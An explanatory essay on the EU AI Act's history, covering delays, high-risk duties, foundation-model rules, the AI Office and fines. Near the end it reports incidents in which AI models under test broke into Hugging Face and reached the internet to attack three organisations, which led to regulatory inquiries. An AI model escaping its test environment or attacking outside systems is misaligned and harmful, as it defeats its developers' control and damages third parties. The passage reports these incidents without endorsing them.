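The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Starting on time would have raised costs, because companies might have had to rebuild expensive compliance systems once the standards arrived. The Commission first proposed linking the start to the availability of such support. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies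 can plan around a fixed date, but the rules will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

The argument about standards is reasonable for providers, who need to know what adequate testing looks like, but weaker for deployers. A welfare office does not need a technical standard to describe whom its software affects and what could go wrong. Governments also caused part of the delay by setting up their authorities late, and the people affected by these systems now wait 16 months longer for protection. The regulation's preamble states that its changes do not reduce the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with the longer wait.

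The grace period may matter even more than the new dates. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that has sold even one copy by then can go on selling the same model to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private users have no such deadline. Providers who update their software often may soon lose the exemption, though the rule also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

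The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, and the grace period covers systems sold before then, so the right probably has little practical effect in the meantime.

The Omnibus also simplified the impact assessment by letting deployers copy relevant parts of their data protection assessment into it or refer to them. This saves duplicate work, and the Parliament had also wanted deployers to carry out the two assessments together. But privacy specialists may not look for every kind of harm. For example, a tool could handle personal data lawfully and still reject too many older applicants.

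### A company screens CVs

A parcel company with 600 employees buys software that scores CVs from 0 to 100. Recruiters see the scores and usually interview only the top twenty applicants. The software gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, including a woman who spent three years caring for her father.

Under the Parliament's position, screening job applications was a listed use, and the risk of discrimination would probably have been significant. If the provider had told the authority it saw no such risk, the authority would have had good grounds to object. The parcel company would have had to assess the software before using it and give equality bodies and trade unions six weeks to comment. One might well have asked about employment gaps, which are common among women who have cared for relatives. The company could then have told recruiters to read every CV with a gap,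 whatever its score. If it had found no workable plan to reduce the risks, it could not have used the software.

The company would not have had to publish its fundamental rights impact assessment, only a summary of its data protection assessment. It would have had to tell the applicant that it used the software and, if she asked, explain the main parameters and the data behind her rejection. She could also have complained to the authority, and gone to court if she heard nothing from it for three months.

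Under the final Act, the software is high-risk too. It profiles applicants, so the exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply, even if the scoring only prepares for the recruiters' decision. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *High-risk AI systems* page confirms that this exemption does not cover profiling. The provider must therefore check its data for bias. The parcel company must assign trained people to oversee the software and tell applicants about it. Because the company is a private employer and provides no public service, it does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a city council using the same software would.

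The applicant can still ask for an explanation. Article 86 may help her where the GDPR does not, because a recruiter made the final decision. She may learn that the gap lowered her score, but only after the company has rejected her. She cannot rely on Article 86 if the provider first sold this software before 2 December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since, because the Act's high-risk rules would not apply.

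## Foundation models and the AI Office

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by purpose, so its duties for high-risk systems would have fallen on companies that built products on general-purpose models, not on the models' developers.

### Models without a purpose

Suppose a company with three employees builds an exam-marking tool on GPT-4. The tool would have been high-risk because marking exams was on the Commission's list. OpenAI would have had no high-risk duties because it did not intend GPT-4 for exams. The small company would have had to check the training data for bias, although only OpenAI could see most of it. A related reason the European Commission now gives for regulating models directly is that companies that build on a model must understand it to meet their own obligations.

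The Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes. The Commission would have adapted the requirements in an implementing act, a measure it can adopt without a new law, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Ministers avoided setting detailed rules for a fast-changing technology, but developers could not tell what they would have to do. A developer could also avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to expect misuse.

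The Parliament distinguished foundation models from general-purpose AI systems. It defined a foundation model as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A general-purpose AI system was one that people could use for many applications it was not specifically designed for. GPT-4 fits the definition of a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. The new duties for developers applied to the foundation model, whether they sold it alone or inside a product.

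The exam-marking company would still have been the provider of a high-risk system, but its suppliers would have had to give it information and technical access. The European Parliament also wanted to protect small companies from unfair contracts (Article 28a). For example, a large supplier could not have imposed a clause that gave it the sole right to decide whether its documentation was good enough. The final Act kept the duty to cooperate but dropped the rule on unfair terms.

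### What Article 28b required

Article 28b (Amendment 399) listed what the developer of a foundation model had to do before releasing it:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them throughout development;
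- follow standards for saving energy once these existed, and make it possible to measure the model's energy use;
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Corrigibility means that people can correct a model's behaviour or stop it. In 2023 nobody knew how to guarantee this for a large language model, or how to explain most of what happens inside one. But the article set no minimum score and required only "appropriate levels", judged by the state of the art, so a developer could have complied by using the best methods available. It mentioned the involvement of independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, so a developer might have argued that its own staff were enough.

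Parliament's position gave providers of generative AI three more duties. They had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, train the model with safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted training data. The creative industry had pressed for copyright protection during the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The summary would have been hard to write because copyright arises automatically and most works are unregistered, so a developer that had copied millions of web pages could not easily have said which ones were copyrighted.

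Open-source foundation models had to meet the same requirements under Article 28b, although the Parliament exempted other open-source components, according to its summary. Covering these models makes sense because a developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. But the required quality management system is a much heavier burden for a group of volunteers than for Google.

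### Ten developers graded against the draft

In June 2023 Bommasani, Klyman, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University tested how far developers already met these requirements. For their paper, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, they identified 22 requirements for foundation models in the Parliament's draft and chose 12 that outsiders could check from public information. They gave each developer 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48.

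| Developer | Model | Points out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face / BigScience | BLOOM | 36 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX | 29 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 25 |
| Cohere | Command | 23 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion v2 | 22 |
| Meta | LLaMA | 21 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | 5 |

Two open models scored highest, and their developers had published a lot about the data and computing power they used. Few developers disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data. The researchers thought that many developers could score in the high 30s or 40s with plausible changes, which suggested that the draft was demanding but workable.

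The scores measured disclosure more than safety. A company that tested its model carefully and published nothing would have scored badly, although Article 28b required companies to show much of this work to authorities rather than to the public. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the table is of little use for judging the companies today.

### Objections from companies and governments

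On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken, published an open letter against the Parliament's text. They objected that it regulated foundation models heavily regardless of how they were used. They wrote that compliance costs and liability risks would drive developers out of Europe and leave the continent dependent on American technology. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body.

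Tudorache answered that the signatories had not read the text carefully, since it already provided for industry-led standards and a light regime based on transparency. He was right about the standards, but Article 28b went well beyond transparency by also requiring risk reduction, testing and quality management.

A more serious challenge came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper during the trilogues. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology. They wanted developers to publish basic information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had a domestic developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The Parliament's negotiators refused to accept a law without binding rules for models.

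The exam-marking tool shows why both sides had a point. Pupils suffer harm only when somebody uses the tool, and a marking error matters more than a bad poem from the same model. But if the bias comes from the training data, the small company can do little about it, and hundreds of other companies may be building on the same flawed model. Rules for applications alone would also not cover dangers that arise before a model has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

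### Two tiers in the final Act

The negotiators kept binding rules but divided the models into two tiers. Providers of all "general-purpose AI models", the final Act's term for foundation models, have documentation and copyright duties. Providers of the riskiest models also have safety duties.

| Subject | Parliament's Article 28b | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks | All foundation models | Models with systemic risk |
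| Model evaluations | All foundation models | Models with systemic risk |
| Checking datasets for bias | All foundation models | No duty to check, but developers must document their methods |
| Information for companies building on the model | All foundation models | All, with an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Energy | Measure use, follow standards | Document consumption |
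| Registration | EU database | Notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| Summary of training data | Copyrighted data, generative AI only | All training content, all models |
| Reporting serious incidents | No separate duty for models | Models with systemic risk |

Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models, and a developer can contest the classification. The Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold for general-purpose models, generally 10^23 operations for a model that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

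The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate computing operations before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing. The Parliament's text avoided this problem by covering every foundation model, but this meant imposing the same duties on a modest model as on the strongest one.

The training-data summary became broader and more practical. Developers summarise all their training content on a Commission template, so they no longer have to work out what is under copyright. OpenAI publishes such summaries, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

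The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out how to comply, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code gave France, Germany and Italy a version of their own code, but backed by a binding law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter.

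According to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, Meta refused to sign the code and argued that the rules stifle innovation. It still has to obey the law. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

### The AI Office that the Parliament wanted

The Commission had proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. The Commission would have chaired it, set its agenda and approved its rules of procedure. The Council wanted a board with one representative per member state, chaired by one of them, and a non-voting seat for the Commission. Both boards would mainly have advised and coordinated.

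The Parliament replaced the proposed AI board with an AI Office, an independent EU body with legal personality and a seat in Brussels (Articles 56 to 58). A management board would have run the Office, with one vote for each country's supervisory authority. The Commission and three specialised EU bodies, including the Fundamental Rights Agency, could have attended without voting. The management board would have appointed an executive director, who would have headed the secretariat and been barred from taking instructions from any government. An advisory forum of companies, trade unions, civil society and academics would have met at least four times a year.

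The office's tasks included mediating between national authorities, coordinating joint investigations and holding regular talks with the developers of foundation models. It also had to decide what counted as a "large training run", record known ones and report on them every year. The Parliament attached no extra duties to such runs. The final Act uses a similar measure to decide which developers must assess their models' risks.

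Despite these tasks, the office could not have ordered a company to do anything. Each country's supervisory authority would have enforced the law, including Article 28b. The office would have coordinated joint investigations of infringements that affected several countries, but the national authorities would have kept the investigative powers. OpenAI might have had to deal with 27 national authorities as well as the office, which would have acted as a mediator. MEPs seem to have seen this weakness, because they asked the Commission to review later whether the office needed stronger enforcement powers.

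### Less independent, but more powerful

The Commission set up the actual AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, before the Parliament had approved the Act, according to CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. Steptoe's *The EU AI Office is established* places the office within the Commission's department for digital policy. It has no legal personality. The final Act also created an AI Board of member states, an advisory forum and a scientific panel, so it keeps parts of all three earlier designs. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the board's tasks as advisory and coordinating.

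Under Article 88 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to use these powers:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if needed.
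3. It can order the developer to comply or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to withdraw the model from the market.

The Commission can also impose fines. The office the Parliament proposed would have had none of these powers, so the AI Office as established is the stronger regulator of models.

It is also less independent, which could matter because the Commission manages the EU's trade relations as well as its AI rules. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law in 2026, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened to make it pay a "very big price", as Soares reports. An executive director outside the Commission might have resisted such pressure more easily. Still, the Parliament's board would have represented authorities from 27 countries, some with AI companies of their own, and independence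 would have been of little use without the power to act.

The Digital Omnibus on AI further strengthened the office in July 2026. The office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). ChatGPT is an example. Its exclusive responsibility also covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities supervise most other systems. These include the exam-marking tool, because its maker did not develop GPT-4. Many countries were slow to prepare for this work. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

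The office's staff is small for these tasks. Soares reports that it had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees, but they depend on the 2027 budget. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Fines

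In all four texts, the maximum fine for a large company is a fixed sum or a share of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €30 million or 6% | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Most high-risk duties | €20 million or 4% | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
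| Rules for general-purpose or foundation models | No such rules | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false information | €10 million or 2% | €10 million or 2% | €5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |

MEPs raised only the top fine, to the 7 percent that news reports concentrated on in 2023. They halved the maximum for most other breaches to 2 percent, but kept 4 percent for poor data governance and lack of transparency in high-risk systems. A developer that ignored Article 28b would have risked a fine of up to 2 percent, compared with 3 percent for breaking the model rules today. Christoph estimates that 3 percent is more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so 2 percent would have been about €6 billion.

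### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

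By then the Hugging Face break-in had made enforcement urgent. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post and called on the office to use its powers more actively. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, what effects they had had in the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

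Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to such failures.

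The same dispute could have arisen under the Parliament's text. Article 28b required developers to reduce risks "prior and throughout development", which fits the incidents well, but developers only had to comply before putting a model on the market or into service. MEPs had also added their own exemption for research. The Commission has so far said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.
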